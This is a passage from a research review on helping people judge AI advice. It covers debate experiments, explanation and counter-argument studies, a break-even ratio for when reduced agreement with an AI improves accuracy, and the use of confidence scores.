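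For comparison, some judges questioned a single advocate, who defended the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing one advocate (p = 0.04). Debates revealed less of the story on average (3.5%, compared with 5.8% for single advocates), so judges' higher accuracy after debates was not simply due to seeing more of it.

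A score encouraged judges to report their confidence honestly and not to prolong the discussion:

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer, and t is the number of extra rounds they requested. Someone who reports 50% immediately scores −1, while someone who gives the right answer only a 5% chance scores −4.3 or lower. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 with one advocate. Judges who heard one advocate were right 74% of the time, but confident mistakes and extra rounds made their average score worse than if they had reported 50% without hearing anything.

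The advantage of debate disappeared when GPT-4 did the debating. Judges were 78% accurate after debates and 80% accurate after questioning a single GPT-4 advocate. GPT-4 often repeated quotations and rarely addressed its opponent's points.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better debates from a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo. The model wrote 16 versions of its argument for each turn, and the system kept the one it rated most persuasive. Debates had three rounds, and software marked which quotations appeared in the story. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after hearing from one advocate and 60% with only the question and the two answers. Letting judges ask the debaters questions made no difference.

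| Who wrote the arguments | Could the judge read the story? | Accuracy without both arguments | Accuracy with both arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, one round | For 90 seconds | 72–74% (story and quotations) | 68–72% |
| People, two rounds | For five minutes | 74.8% (story and quotations) | 72.2% |
| People, as many rounds as the judge wanted | No | 74% (one advocate) | 84% |
| GPT-4, as many rounds as the judge wanted | No | 80% (one advocate) | 78% |
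| GPT-4-Turbo, three rounds | No | 78% (one advocate) | 88% |

The number of rounds probably does not explain why the later experiments succeeded. Rebuttals did not help Parrish and colleagues' judges, and Khan and colleagues' AI judges did not become more accurate after the first two rounds. However, Michael and colleagues found that in a quarter of the debates where judges chose wrongly, the judges had stopped after one round. Genuine quotations cannot be the whole explanation either, because the judges in the unsuccessful experiments also had them.

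More importantly, the experiments differed in what judges had besides the arguments. Parrish and colleagues let all judges look at the story, and compared giving them arguments and quotations with giving them quotations alone. In the other experiments, judges learned about the story only from the advocates. Those experiments show that hearing from two advocates is better than hearing from one, but they don't show that the arguments add anything to the quotations.

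Khan and colleagues tested this with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. It was most accurate when it saw only quotations, less accurate with both quotations and arguments, and least accurate with only arguments. Arguments made it easier for the side defending the wrong answer to mislead the judge. If people respond similarly, a doctor might do better with the test results that favour each of two diagnoses than with a written argument for each.

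The judges also had more practice than most users would. Khan and colleagues trained 30 people and kept 21, choosing those who agreed with the others and explained their decisions well.

### A single adviser who is usually right

Comparing debate with a single advocate who is wrong half the time makes debate look more useful than it might be in practice, because most systems that advise people are right more often. Michael and colleagues chose this comparison to represent a worst case, in which an AI has learned to sound truthful without being truthful.

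In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. GPT-4o argued either both sides or only one, citing sources. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 sessions with one advocate.

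The second figure is an average of two different results. Judges ended up about 84% accurate when the lone advocate defended the truth, but only about 37% accurate when it defended a falsehood. (Both figures combine judges who initially agreed with the advocate and judges who initially disagreed.) If people reacted the same way to an adviser that was right 70% of the time, they would be about as accurate as they were after a debate. With an adviser that was right 90% of the time, they would be about 79% accurate.

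Debate did help people who already had the right answer keep it. Among those with mainstream views, a lone advocate turned a right answer into a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions, compared with 8.6% for debate. Debate also made judges' confidence more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.231 compared with 0.335 (lower is better, and always reporting 50% would score 0.25).

A newer experiment used a much stronger model but found lower final accuracy. Carro and colleagues had people judge debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate (p = 0.028) but did not improve when judges heard only one advocate.

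This is a real gain, but guessing between two statements would give 50%. Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related questions the debate had not covered. Accuracy on those questions rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but with a p value of 1.0, that rise is no evidence of a benefit. Groups of judges who combined their answers by weighted voting did better, going from 45.8% to 65.3%.

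Carro and colleagues relied on Opus knowing more than the judges, and did not give it a text hidden from the judges to quote from. That may be one reason their judges did so much worse than those in Khan and colleagues' study, who scored 88%. Another may be that Khan and colleagues used fictional stories, so hardly any of their judges had an opinion to overcome.

### Letting people read the evidence

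If much of the benefit comes from evidence, designers could show people the evidence without the arguments. In Si and colleagues' study, people who read Wikipedia passages were about as accurate as those who read ChatGPT's explanation, and relied far less on its mistakes. But they took 2.5 minutes per claim instead of one, and people using a real AI tool may not bother to read the passages.

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, made the evidence easy to reach. They showed 208 people eight claims each, with a language model's verdict, its certainty and two documents that opened with a click on the same screen. The verdict was right for half the claims. Participants had five minutes to choose between using the verdict and doing more research. One group read an explanation of the verdict. Another read an explanation of why the model was certain or uncertain, which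 pointed out where the documents agreed or conflicted with the claim. A third saw only the verdict and certainty. (A doctoral thesis by one of the researchers, Sun (2026), *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, reprints the same experiment.)

| | Explanation of the verdict | Explanation of the uncertainty | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used a right verdict | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
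| Used a wrong verdict | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Opened every document | 57% | 55% | 83% |

The type of explanation made no significant difference to how often people used the verdicts. One type, the uncertainty explanation, came closest to a two-sided argument but did not make a full case for the opposite verdict. Participants said they used the documents in 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other information.

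Warren and colleagues think access to evidence may have stopped explanations from causing over-reliance. This fits an earlier experiment with 308 people in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025). In that experiment, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but people relied less on wrong answers when the system listed sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. However, Warren and colleagues' experiment cannot show what would have happened without the documents, because everyone in it had them.

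Explanations may also discourage people from checking. People who received one were much less likely to open every document, perhaps because they thought the explanation had told them enough. Two full arguments could have the same effect, since someone who has read a case for each side may feel there is nothing left to look up.

### How persuasive can a wrong answer be?

Language models have become very good at changing people's minds. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a British policy by text with either an AI or a human. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the policies and spent about eight hours preparing. They moved people's opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI moved them by 4.6 points more. Among people who at first opposed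 the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the kind of persuader.

The AI seems to have won largely by giving more information. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

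These conversations were about policies, which have no agreed right answer, and nobody argued the other side. They show how far a single argument can move people, but they don't show whether people would choose the wrong side after reading arguments for both. Rahman and colleagues' results are closer to answering that question. When a single advocate argued for a false answer, about half of the judges who had started with the right answer abandoned it.

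Whether a second advocate solves this problem depends on which answer benefits more from better arguments, the right one or the wrong one. Khan and colleagues compared debaters of different skill, using GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the right answer, and this advantage grew with their skill, so the judge was more accurate when the debaters were more skilled. When there was only one advocate, greater skill made the judge less accurate.

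Michael and colleagues found a similar pattern with human judges. When skilled people replaced GPT-4 in making the arguments, the judges' accuracy rose from 78% to 84% with debates but fell from 80% to 74% with a single advocate. Neither change was large enough to rule out chance.

Training might strengthen this advantage. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), researchers trained some models to win debates and others to persuade a judge without an opponent. They then showed judges one argument for each answer, with no rebuttals. The two kinds of model were equally helpful before training, but afterward judges were more accurate with arguments from the models trained to debate. Those models had apparently learned to write arguments that made the truth easier to find.

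Other evidence suggests that tests with older models made two-sided arguments look safer than they are. Michael and colleagues' judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 argued alone for a wrong answer, compared with 74% when it argued for a right one, perhaps because they often caught it lying badly. But skilled humans who defended a wrong answer deceived judges 40% of the time. In Si and colleagues' study, ChatGPT sometimes argued against the side it was assigned, and Khan and colleagues' debaters sometimes conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. A more capable model may not give readers these clues.

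Designers can limit the length of both arguments so that neither side wins just by writing more. In Parrish and colleagues' one-round experiment, every ten extra words in an argument made judges about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose the answer it supported, and each extra quotation added about 4.2 points. Khan and colleagues gave both debaters the same word limit, partly because their AI judges preferred longer arguments even when they were worse.

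Giving both answers equal space does not help if readers cannot check either side's claims. Khan and colleagues warn that, without verified quotations, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer was correct.

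## Do counter-arguments help users understand how the system reasons?

Most experiments so far have measured only people's decisions. Researchers have to ask people about the AI itself to find out whether counter-arguments improve their understanding of it. Researchers use "understanding" to mean at least three things: predicting the AI's output (*forward simulation*), predicting how a change to the input would alter that output (*counterfactual simulation*), and feeling that you understand the AI.

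Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, measured all three. (This is Mohit Bansal, not the Gagan Bansal who led the book-review experiment.) They recruited 32 undergraduates and used two classifiers, one that labelled film reviews positive or negative and one that predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

For forward simulation, students studied 16 examples with the classifier's outputs, then predicted its outputs for 16 or 32 new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations added and predicted the new cases again. The improvement between the two attempts measured how much the explanations had helped, though seeing the examples twice may also have improved the predictions.

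For counterfactual simulation, students saw a case, the classifier's output and an altered version of the case. One review, "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", became "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two". The classifier had called the original positive, and students had to say whether it would still do so. (It did.)

The researchers measured the feeling of understanding by asking students to rate from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did".

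The classifier was wrong on half the cases. If it had usually been right, students could have scored well by judging the reviews themselves, without knowing anything about the classifier.

Counterfactual simulation matches Weld's standard of understanding and is less demanding than forward simulation. Someone who can predict every output can also predict how changing the input would affect the output. But a user may know that deleting "dull" makes a review look more positive to the model without knowing which label the model will give it.

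### "Why" and "why not"

Practitioners interviewed for *Questioning the AI* (2020) said that users ask "why not" after surprising outputs, but that the available software could answer only "why". One complained that highlighting the words behind a prediction did not explain an error.

In *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems*, Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009) compared explanations of why a system produced its output with explanations of why it did not produce a different one. More than 200 participants saw examples of a system at work, with different types of explanation, and then took a test on how it worked. "Why" explanations led to better understanding and more trust, while participants given "why not" explanations understood the system less well but still performed adequately.

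One possible reason is that a "why not" explanation lists conditions the case failed to meet, so the reader must reverse them to work out the rule. These explanations were also contrastive, not counter-arguments, so the experiment shows only that information about a rejected outcome does not necessarily teach people more than information about the chosen one.

Two of the five kinds of explanation Hase and Bansal tested came closer to showing the case for the other outcome. LIME listed the features that counted for and against a prediction. The other showed the input being edited one step at a time until the classifier changed its answer. LIME raised students' accuracy by 11 percentage points on the income records (p = 0.014) but by only one point on the film reviews. The step-by-step edits made no significant difference on either.

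Even the LIME result is uncertain. Two of Hase and Bansal's 20 comparisons had a P value below 0.05, and chance alone would produce about one. The margins of error were around 10 points, so the study could also have missed useful improvements.

Higher ratings from students did not predict more correct answers on either task. On film reviews, students rated LIME highest, at 4.78 out of 7, despite its one-point gain.

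Letting people experiment more did not solve the problem. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants could change the input and see new predictions and explanations before the test. They still did only slightly better than guessing, and explanations did not help, even when the model simply added up a weight for each word.

*Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (2023) likewise found no good evidence that explanations helped people choose between image classifiers or predict what a classifier would do with an altered image. An idealised explanation did help more people notice that one classifier detected cars and the other detected buses and trains. So people can learn something true about a model without doing measurably better at a task that depends on knowing it.

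### Why this word and not that one?

A language model chooses each word from tens of thousands, so an explanation of one choice can be too general to be useful. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) gives the example of GPT-2 completing "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". An ordinary explanation tends to highlight "from", which calls for a verb ending in "-ing" but would suit "crying" or "walking" just as well. A contrastive explanation highlights the words that favored "barking" over a specific alternative. If the alternative is "crying", it highlights "dog". If the alternative is "walking", it highlights "stop", because people usually want to stop something unpleasant.

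One of their methods, erasure, removes each input word in turn and compares the effect on the two candidates:

contrastive score = (fall in the predicted word's score) − (fall in the foil's score)

Suppose removing "dog" lowers the score for "barking" by 3 and the score for "crying" by 1. The contrastive score is the difference, 2, so "dog" is evidence for "barking". A negative score would mean the word is evidence for the answer the model did not choose, so the full set of scores includes any evidence for that answer. Another method uses gradients to estimate each word's influence from how sensitive the model's output is to that word.

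Ten graduate students in machine learning then guessed which of two words GPT-2 had predicted in 4,000 cases, 800 for each display. GPT-2 was wrong in half of the cases.

| Explanation | Correct guesses | Correct guesses when GPT-2 was wrong | Explanations that students found useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 48.3% | – |
| Gradient: why this word | 64.0% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Gradient: why this word and not the other | 65.6% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
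| Erasure: why this word | 63.1% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Erasure: why this word and not the other | 64.6% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

Yin and Neubig report that the contrastive versions were significantly better. But each advantage was only 12 or 13 more correct guesses out of 800, and a simple comparison of the totals would not rule out chance. When GPT-2 was wrong, students did little better than guessing at random with any of the displays. The contrastive version of erasure improved students' opinion of the explanations far more than it improved their guesses.

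The students also saw an explanation of the choice they were trying to guess. Hase and Bansal avoided this in their forward test by explaining examples other than the ones students had to predict. Yin and Neubig's experiment shows how well people can work out GPT-2's choice from an explanation of it, but not whether they learned to predict GPT-2 without an explanation.

### Correcting the user's likely mistake

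In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) used other people's answers to predict the foil that a user probably had in mind. They asked online workers to choose the best of seven kinds of exercise for invented people, and analysed the results for 628 of the workers.

One of the invented people, Natalie, is 62, retired and not very active. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible. A model trained on other workers' unaided choices predicted that many people would pick resistance training for her, but the AI recommended pilates. According to the explanation, resistance training might build more muscle, but pilates was better for flexibility.

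Workers answered five questions alone, then 14 with the AI's help, then another five alone. The researchers measured learning by the score on the last five, adjusted for the score on the first five.

| What workers saw | Correct on the last five questions | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | – |
| Reasons for the AI's choice | 39% | 58% |
| The AI's choice compared with people's likely choice | 47% | 58% |
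| The AI's choice compared with a random one | 41% | 54% |
| The AI's choice compared with the worker's own first answer | 43% | 59% |

Workers who saw the AI's choice compared with people's likely choice learned significantly more than those who saw only reasons for the AI's choice (p = 0.02), a difference of about 0.4 questions out of five. They also learned more than workers who saw the AI's choice compared with a random alternative, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). While they had the AI's help, they were about as accurate (56%) as workers who saw only its reasons (58%).

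These explanations mention another answer only to say why the AI's is better, so it isn't surprising that over-reliance did not fall. They also had little chance to reduce it in this experiment. When the AI was wrong, the researchers had it recommend the mistake people were most likely to make, and the explanation defended that answer against their next most likely mistake, which Buçinca and colleagues consider even worse. They suggest testing what happens when the alternative is better than the AI's choice, which is when a counter-argument would be most useful.

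The experiment measured what workers learned about exercise rather than about the AI, because the last five questions asked for the best exercise and not for what the AI would recommend. The two answers differ whenever the AI is wrong, as it was on four of the 14 questions. Someone who had learned only about exercise would expect the AI to give the right answer, but someone who understood the AI would predict its mistakes.

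How competent workers felt was also unrelated to how much they had improved. Those who answered first and then read why the AI's choice was better felt less competent than those who saw a predicted foil, though the two groups did not differ significantly in learning.

### Deciding well without understanding, and the reverse

A counter-argument can improve a decision without explaining anything about the AI that made the prediction. In the hotel-review study by Reingold and colleagues, people accepted fewer of one model's mistakes after seeing a second model's argument for the opposite answer. But the words highlighted in that argument showed what had influenced the second model, so someone who studied them carefully would learn almost nothing about how the first model would judge a different review.

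Weld and Bansal describe a model that estimated patients' risk of dying from pneumonia. It gave lower estimates for patients with a history of asthma, probably because the asthma patients in its data had received prompt and aggressive treatment.

Suppose this model predicts a high risk for an elderly patient with asthma, and the program also shows the evidence for a low risk, which would include asthma. A doctor would see that this is a bad argument and rightly continue to treat the patient as high-risk. But the doctor would also learn that the model may badly underestimate the danger to other patients whose asthma has gone untreated. An engineer could also correct the model by setting the weight for asthma to zero.

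Editing a counter-argument to make it more sensible can remove what it would have revealed about the AI. A language model asked to argue that the same patient was at low risk would probably leave out asthma, because it is not a convincing reason, and might point to a normal blood test instead. This would be a better argument, and might help the doctor with a different patient, but it would hide the flaw in the predictive model.

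Sun separates three qualities of an explanation: faithfulness, plausibility (whether it seems coherent and understandable to people) and utility (whether it helps them achieve their goal). The asthma evidence is faithful but not plausible. Its utility depends on the reader, since it would help the engineer repair the model but not help the doctor decide about this patient.

### Good explanations that do not help

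Researchers often judge explanations by how well they read. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations that read well are also useful. They took a method that had scored well for plausibility, coherence and comprehensibility in an earlier study, and had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 use it to explain another model's forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. The same two language models then acted as the users, so the results may not apply to people. None of the explanations included arguments for a different forecast.

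In the task closest to Weld and Bansal's test of understanding, the researchers changed the three features that had most influenced a forecast and asked the language models to predict whether the new forecast would be higher, lower or about the same. The models were right 57.9% of the time when given a written explanation of the original forecast and 53.3% when given only the numbers behind it. This difference could be due to chance.

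In another task, participants estimated the size of a forecast's error. Some saw an explanation written for a different week, which should have been useless.

| Explanation | Correct estimates of the error | Average confidence, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| For the right week | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| For a different week | 45.8% | 3.90 |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the three conditions. The right explanation raised confidence slightly but significantly, and the wrong one may have had a similar effect (p = 0.051). Lukassen and colleagues conclude that having text to read increased confidence, regardless of its content.

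The most worrying result came from forecasts that the researchers had made unreliable by altering the figures for earlier weeks. The language models flagged 30% of these forecasts when given no explanation but only 15% when given one. Explanations also reduced false alarms about normal forecasts, from 5% to about 2%. Lukassen and colleagues describe the first drop as a reduced ability to spot unreliable forecasts, but on the measure of sensitivity that Benk and Miller used, the models scored about 1.1 with and without explanations. Explanations seem to have made the models less likely to call any forecast unreliable, rather than worse at telling good forecasts from bad ones.

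This would still be dangerous if missing an unreliable forecast did much more harm than a false alarm. Lukassen and colleagues suggest showing a separate warning about unusual inputs before the explanation. They also list dissenting explanations and devil's advocates as possible remedies, but have not tested whether any of these would help.

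## When does less agreement with the AI make decisions better?

Counter-arguments often make people reject more of the AI's answers, including some right ones. Whether this improves decisions depends on how many right and wrong answers people reject, and therefore on how often the AI is right.

Suppose a task has two possible answers and the AI is right with probability p. A counter-argument lowers people's rate of agreement with the AI by x when it is right and by y when it is wrong. Every extra rejection of a wrong answer produces a correct decision, and every extra rejection of a right answer produces a mistake, so:

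change in accuracy = (1 − p) × y − p × x

If x is above zero, accuracy rises only when:

y / x > p / (1 − p)

The right-hand side is the *break-even ratio*, the number of right answers the AI gives for each wrong one. The invented AI that Ana and Ben used was right on 80 of 100 questions, so its ratio is 4. If a counter-argument made people reject an additional 5% of the 80 right answers, they would lose four correct decisions. To make up for this, they would have to reject an additional 20% of the 20 wrong answers.

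Three experiments from earlier sections measured both changes, so we can compare them with the break-even ratio.

| Change to the display | Fall in agreement when the AI was wrong (y) | Fall in agreement when the AI was right (x) | y / x | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues: adding second opinions that mostly agreed with the AI | 12.0 points | 6.1 points | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Si and colleagues: two arguments in place of a verdict and explanation | 21 points | 14 points | 1.5 | 3.5 |
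| Palod and colleagues: adding the case against the AI's answer | 11.1 points | 6.3 points | 1.8 | 1.0 |

With all three displays, agreement fell more when the AI was wrong than when it was right. Only the last display improved accuracy, and its AI was wrong half the time. If y/x stayed the same, these displays would leave accuracy unchanged with an AI that was right on 60–66% of cases. These figures are rough because the experiments were small and a different AI would make different mistakes. When a more accurate AI is right, the counter-arguments might also be weaker and easier to dismiss.

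The rule treats all mistakes as equally bad, but a designer can adjust it when some do more harm than others. Suppose that when an AI reports no tumour, it is right 95% of the time, which gives a break-even ratio of 19. If missing a tumour does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the ratio falls to 1.9. When the AI reports a tumour, the same difference in harm multiplies the ratio by ten. A hospital might therefore want to show counter-arguments mainly when the AI reports no tumour.

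### Rejecting an answer without finding the right one

When there are more than two possible answers, someone who rejects a wrong one may choose another wrong one. If they find the right answer with probability q, the rule becomes:

y / x > p / [q × (1 − p)]

In Bansal and colleagues' study, the AI answered 13 of 20 law school admission questions correctly. The break-even ratio would be 1.9 if everyone who rejected a wrong answer found the right one, and 5.6 if they picked at random from the other three options.

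The ratio can be above 1 even when the AI is usually wrong. In the study by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini answered 46 of the 122 questions correctly. When it was wrong, people who rejected its suggestions were right 28.9% of the time. Using that figure for q gives a ratio of 2.1.

A counter-argument can raise q by pointing people to the right answer, which a general warning cannot do. But it can also lower q by making a good case for another wrong answer. Designers can avoid this problem by asking people only to accept or reject the prediction, as Nguyen and colleagues did in a bird identification task, but then someone else has to identify the bird when people reject the prediction.

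### Which cases come with a counter-argument

In the hotel-review study by Reingold and colleagues, the AI was right on 12 of 20 reviews, so the break-even ratio was 1.5. The same model was usually about 87% accurate, which gives a ratio of 6.7. If a dissenting explanation lowered agreement by 15 percentage points when the model was wrong and 10 when it was right, users' accuracy would stay the same on the study's 20 reviews but fall by almost 7 points on a typical set. Reingold and colleagues acknowledge that their reviews were unusually hard for the model and recommend testing a stronger one on more examples.

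However, the ratio of 6.7 would apply only if every review came with a dissenting explanation. In practice, one is available only when the second model disagrees with the first, so the relevant ratio is of the first model's right predictions to its wrong ones in those cases. The researchers wanted an even balance of right and wrong predictions when they chose 20 reviews from their 32 disagreements, but only 8 of the 20 had wrong predictions, probably because there were no others. If so, the first model was right in 24 of the disagreements and wrong in 8, a ratio of 3.

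The ratio also depends on how developers train the second model. When Reingold and colleagues trained one without rewarding disagreement, the ratio for the predictions it disputed was only 0.9, so users would gain slightly even if they came to doubt them all equally. When they penalized agreement with the first model most heavily, the ratio rose to 2.8.

### Using the AI's confidence to decide

Bansal and colleagues' adaptive display showed a counter-argument only when the AI's confidence was below the median. This rule split the 50 reviews the same way in each of their two review tasks.

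| Reviews | AI right | AI wrong | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 42 | 8 | 5.3 |
| Low confidence | 18 | 7 | 2.6 |
| High confidence | 24 | 1 | 24 |

Showing counter-arguments only for the low-confidence reviews halves the ratio and still covers seven of the AI's eight mistakes. To improve decisions on the high-confidence reviews, a counter-argument would have to reduce agreement with the one wrong prediction more than 24 times as much as agreement with the right ones. It is hard to imagine a display that could do this.

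If users see counter-arguments only when the AI is unsure, nobody challenges its confident mistakes. One such mistake in 50 reviews may not matter much, but the same rate would leave 200 unchallenged in 10,000. Showing a counter-argument for every confident prediction would probably do more harm than good, so designers need another way to find these mistakes. A second model might help, since it can disagree when the first is confident.

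Bansal and colleagues chose the median as their threshold for convenience and left the search for a better one to later work, but the break-even rule could be used to find one. If a display's y/x is 2, as in Lu and colleagues' experiment, it should help only when the AI has less than a 67% chance of being right. That would include the book review with a confidence of 62.7%. But the actual threshold for book reviews was 88.9%, and for a prediction just below that, the display should help only if its y/x is more than about 8. The adaptive display may have failed to improve accuracy partly because it gave users the case against too many predictions that were probably right.

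A counter-argument also has to do more than make people generally sceptical. If agreement falls equally whether the AI is right or wrong, y/x is 1, and accuracy rises only if the AI is right less than half the time. But a two-way classifier predicts whichever answer it scores as more likely, so its confidence is never below 50%. If its scores are accurate, uniform doubt will make people less accurate at any confidence above 50%. They can improve only by using information the score leaves out, such as a passage they interpret more accurately than the classifier or a second model's prediction.

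### An AI that far outperforms doctors

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system the company tested on 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, an earlier paper on the system, describes the test. A doctor or AI starts with a short summary of the patient and must ask another model for any further details. MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the cases, compared with 36% for generalist doctors who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

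Suppose a doctor sees MAI-DxO's diagnosis for 100 of the very difficult cases, and finds the right diagnosis 36% of the time after rejecting a wrong one. The break-even ratio is about 14. Even if a counter-argument led the doctor to reject all 17 wrong diagnoses and none of the right ones, the doctor would correct only about six. Rejecting seven right diagnoses would more than cancel this gain.

The 36% is only a guess at q. It could be too high if the AI's mistakes are on cases that are also unusually hard for doctors, or too low if a good counter-argument helps doctors find the right diagnosis. Specialists might also do better, and *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, cites a criticism that specialists or teams would normally handle cases this difficult. But even for a doctor who always found the right diagnosis after rejecting a wrong one, the ratio would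 be 4.9.

When the AI is much more accurate than people, relying on it too little is likely to do more harm than relying on it too much. In one of the earlier studies that Bansal and colleagues reviewed, for example, people's estimates of house prices were off by an average of $331,000 when they worked alone and $232,000 when they had a model's help, but the model's own estimates were off by an average of $200,000.

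A hospital may still want a doctor to make the decision, and the system may do worse on real patients than on written cases. The doctor can also order a test before accepting or rejecting the AI's diagnosis. If a counter-argument for a blood clot leads the doctor to order a quick scan, they can still accept the original diagnosis when the scan is clear. A false alarm then results in an unnecessary scan rather than a wrong diagnosis, so counter-arguments could be worthwhile even with a very accurate AI.

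The AI can also test its answer against counter-arguments before giving it. According to 박, MAI-DxO simulates a panel of doctors who each propose diagnoses, then debate and check them. If this process already corrects the mistakes that counter-arguments would expose, showing those arguments to a user who is less accurate than the AI may only reduce agreement with its right answers.

### The effort of checking

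People can reject an AI's wrong answers without also rejecting its right ones if they check properly, but checking takes effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that people weigh this effort against the benefit of being right. If checking an explanation is about as hard as doing the task alone, many will just accept the AI's answer. If the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check, they should check more often and over-rely on the AI less.

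The researchers tested this in five studies with 731 people in total. In most of them, participants had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the AI's chosen exit, while others also saw a highlighted path to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could find the mistake.

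| What the researchers varied | Effect on over-reliance |
|---|---|
| Adding a highlighted path in small or medium mazes | No clear change |
| Adding a highlighted path in large mazes | Lower |
| Written directions instead of a highlighted path, in medium and large mazes | Higher |
| Turning the path blue after it crossed a wall, in large mazes | Fell to 0% |
| Paying 50 cents for a correct answer instead of 1 cent, in large mazes | Lower |

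The highlighted path also improved accuracy in the large mazes. People given written directions, such as "left, up, right", over-relied on the AI about as much as people given no explanation. The 0% result comes from only 15 people in an exploratory study, but it fits the theory because the blue section made the mistake visible at a glance.

In the last study, 76 people could give up part of a 100-credit reward for an explanation. On average, they gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in a medium maze than in a small one, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions. People therefore seem to value an explanation more when it saves them more effort.

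This may help explain why counter-arguments had so little effect in Bansal and colleagues' experiment. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that the reviews were too easy for explanations to save much work, while the explanations for the law school questions were too hard to check. Workers took about 17 seconds to judge a review and about a minute to answer a law school question. A second argument gives people more to read, which can make checking less attractive unless the argument takes them straight to a decisive fact.

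The maze results may not carry over to most uses of counter-arguments. A path can prove that an exit is right or wrong, but a highlighted sentence in a book review or a list of symptoms that fit influenza can't prove the answer. Reingold and colleagues deliberately chose a task where explanations could not prove the answer. The highlighted path also supported only the AI's choice, so a one-sided explanation can reduce over-reliance if its mistakes are easy to see. A designer who can provide such an explanation may not need a counter-argument.

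### Confidence scores and stated limitations

A confidence score takes much less effort to read than an argument. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to predict from personal details whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made their own prediction first, then chose between it and the AI's. Some saw a message showing how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people.

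Without the confidence score, participants were about equally likely to choose the AI's prediction whatever its confidence. With the score, they chose the AI more often when its confidence was above 80%, with little difference below that. This held even when they had to choose before seeing the AI's prediction. The score therefore improved trust calibration, mostly by making people more willing to follow high-confidence predictions.

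Showing the AI's confidence scores did not make participants' final answers significantly more accurate. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own, and the AI was right 75% of the time. The AI was more accurate than they were at every level of confidence, so people who doubted an uncertain prediction had no better answer to replace it with. The researchers suggest that confidence scores would help more if people and the AI found different cases difficult. They tried to create this situation by telling some participants the marital status of the person in each case, which their AI did not have, but this made no significant difference.

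In a second experiment, nine people saw bars showing how much each detail had contributed to the AI's prediction. The bars did not improve trust calibration or accuracy, although people could have used them to spot uncertain predictions, where the evidence on the two sides would look nearly balanced. Nine people are too few to rule out a modest benefit, but the confidence score clearly affected trust in groups of the same size.

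Confidence scores can help when people and the AI have different strengths. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the AI's prediction and confidence were 20.1% more accurate on the law school questions than unaided people, in relative terms, but only 2.2% more accurate on book reviews. The AI was right about many law school questions that people found hard, but about few such book reviews. No group saw the prediction without the score, so the score may account for only part of the improvement.

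Developers could also describe the AI's weaknesses before people start using it. This takes even less of the user's time, because they read the description only once. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 418 people in Britain. Participants saw an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions and rated how much they trusted each one and how accurate they thought it was. One group had first learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the AI's assessment. The other groups had seen only examples of its output or no examples.

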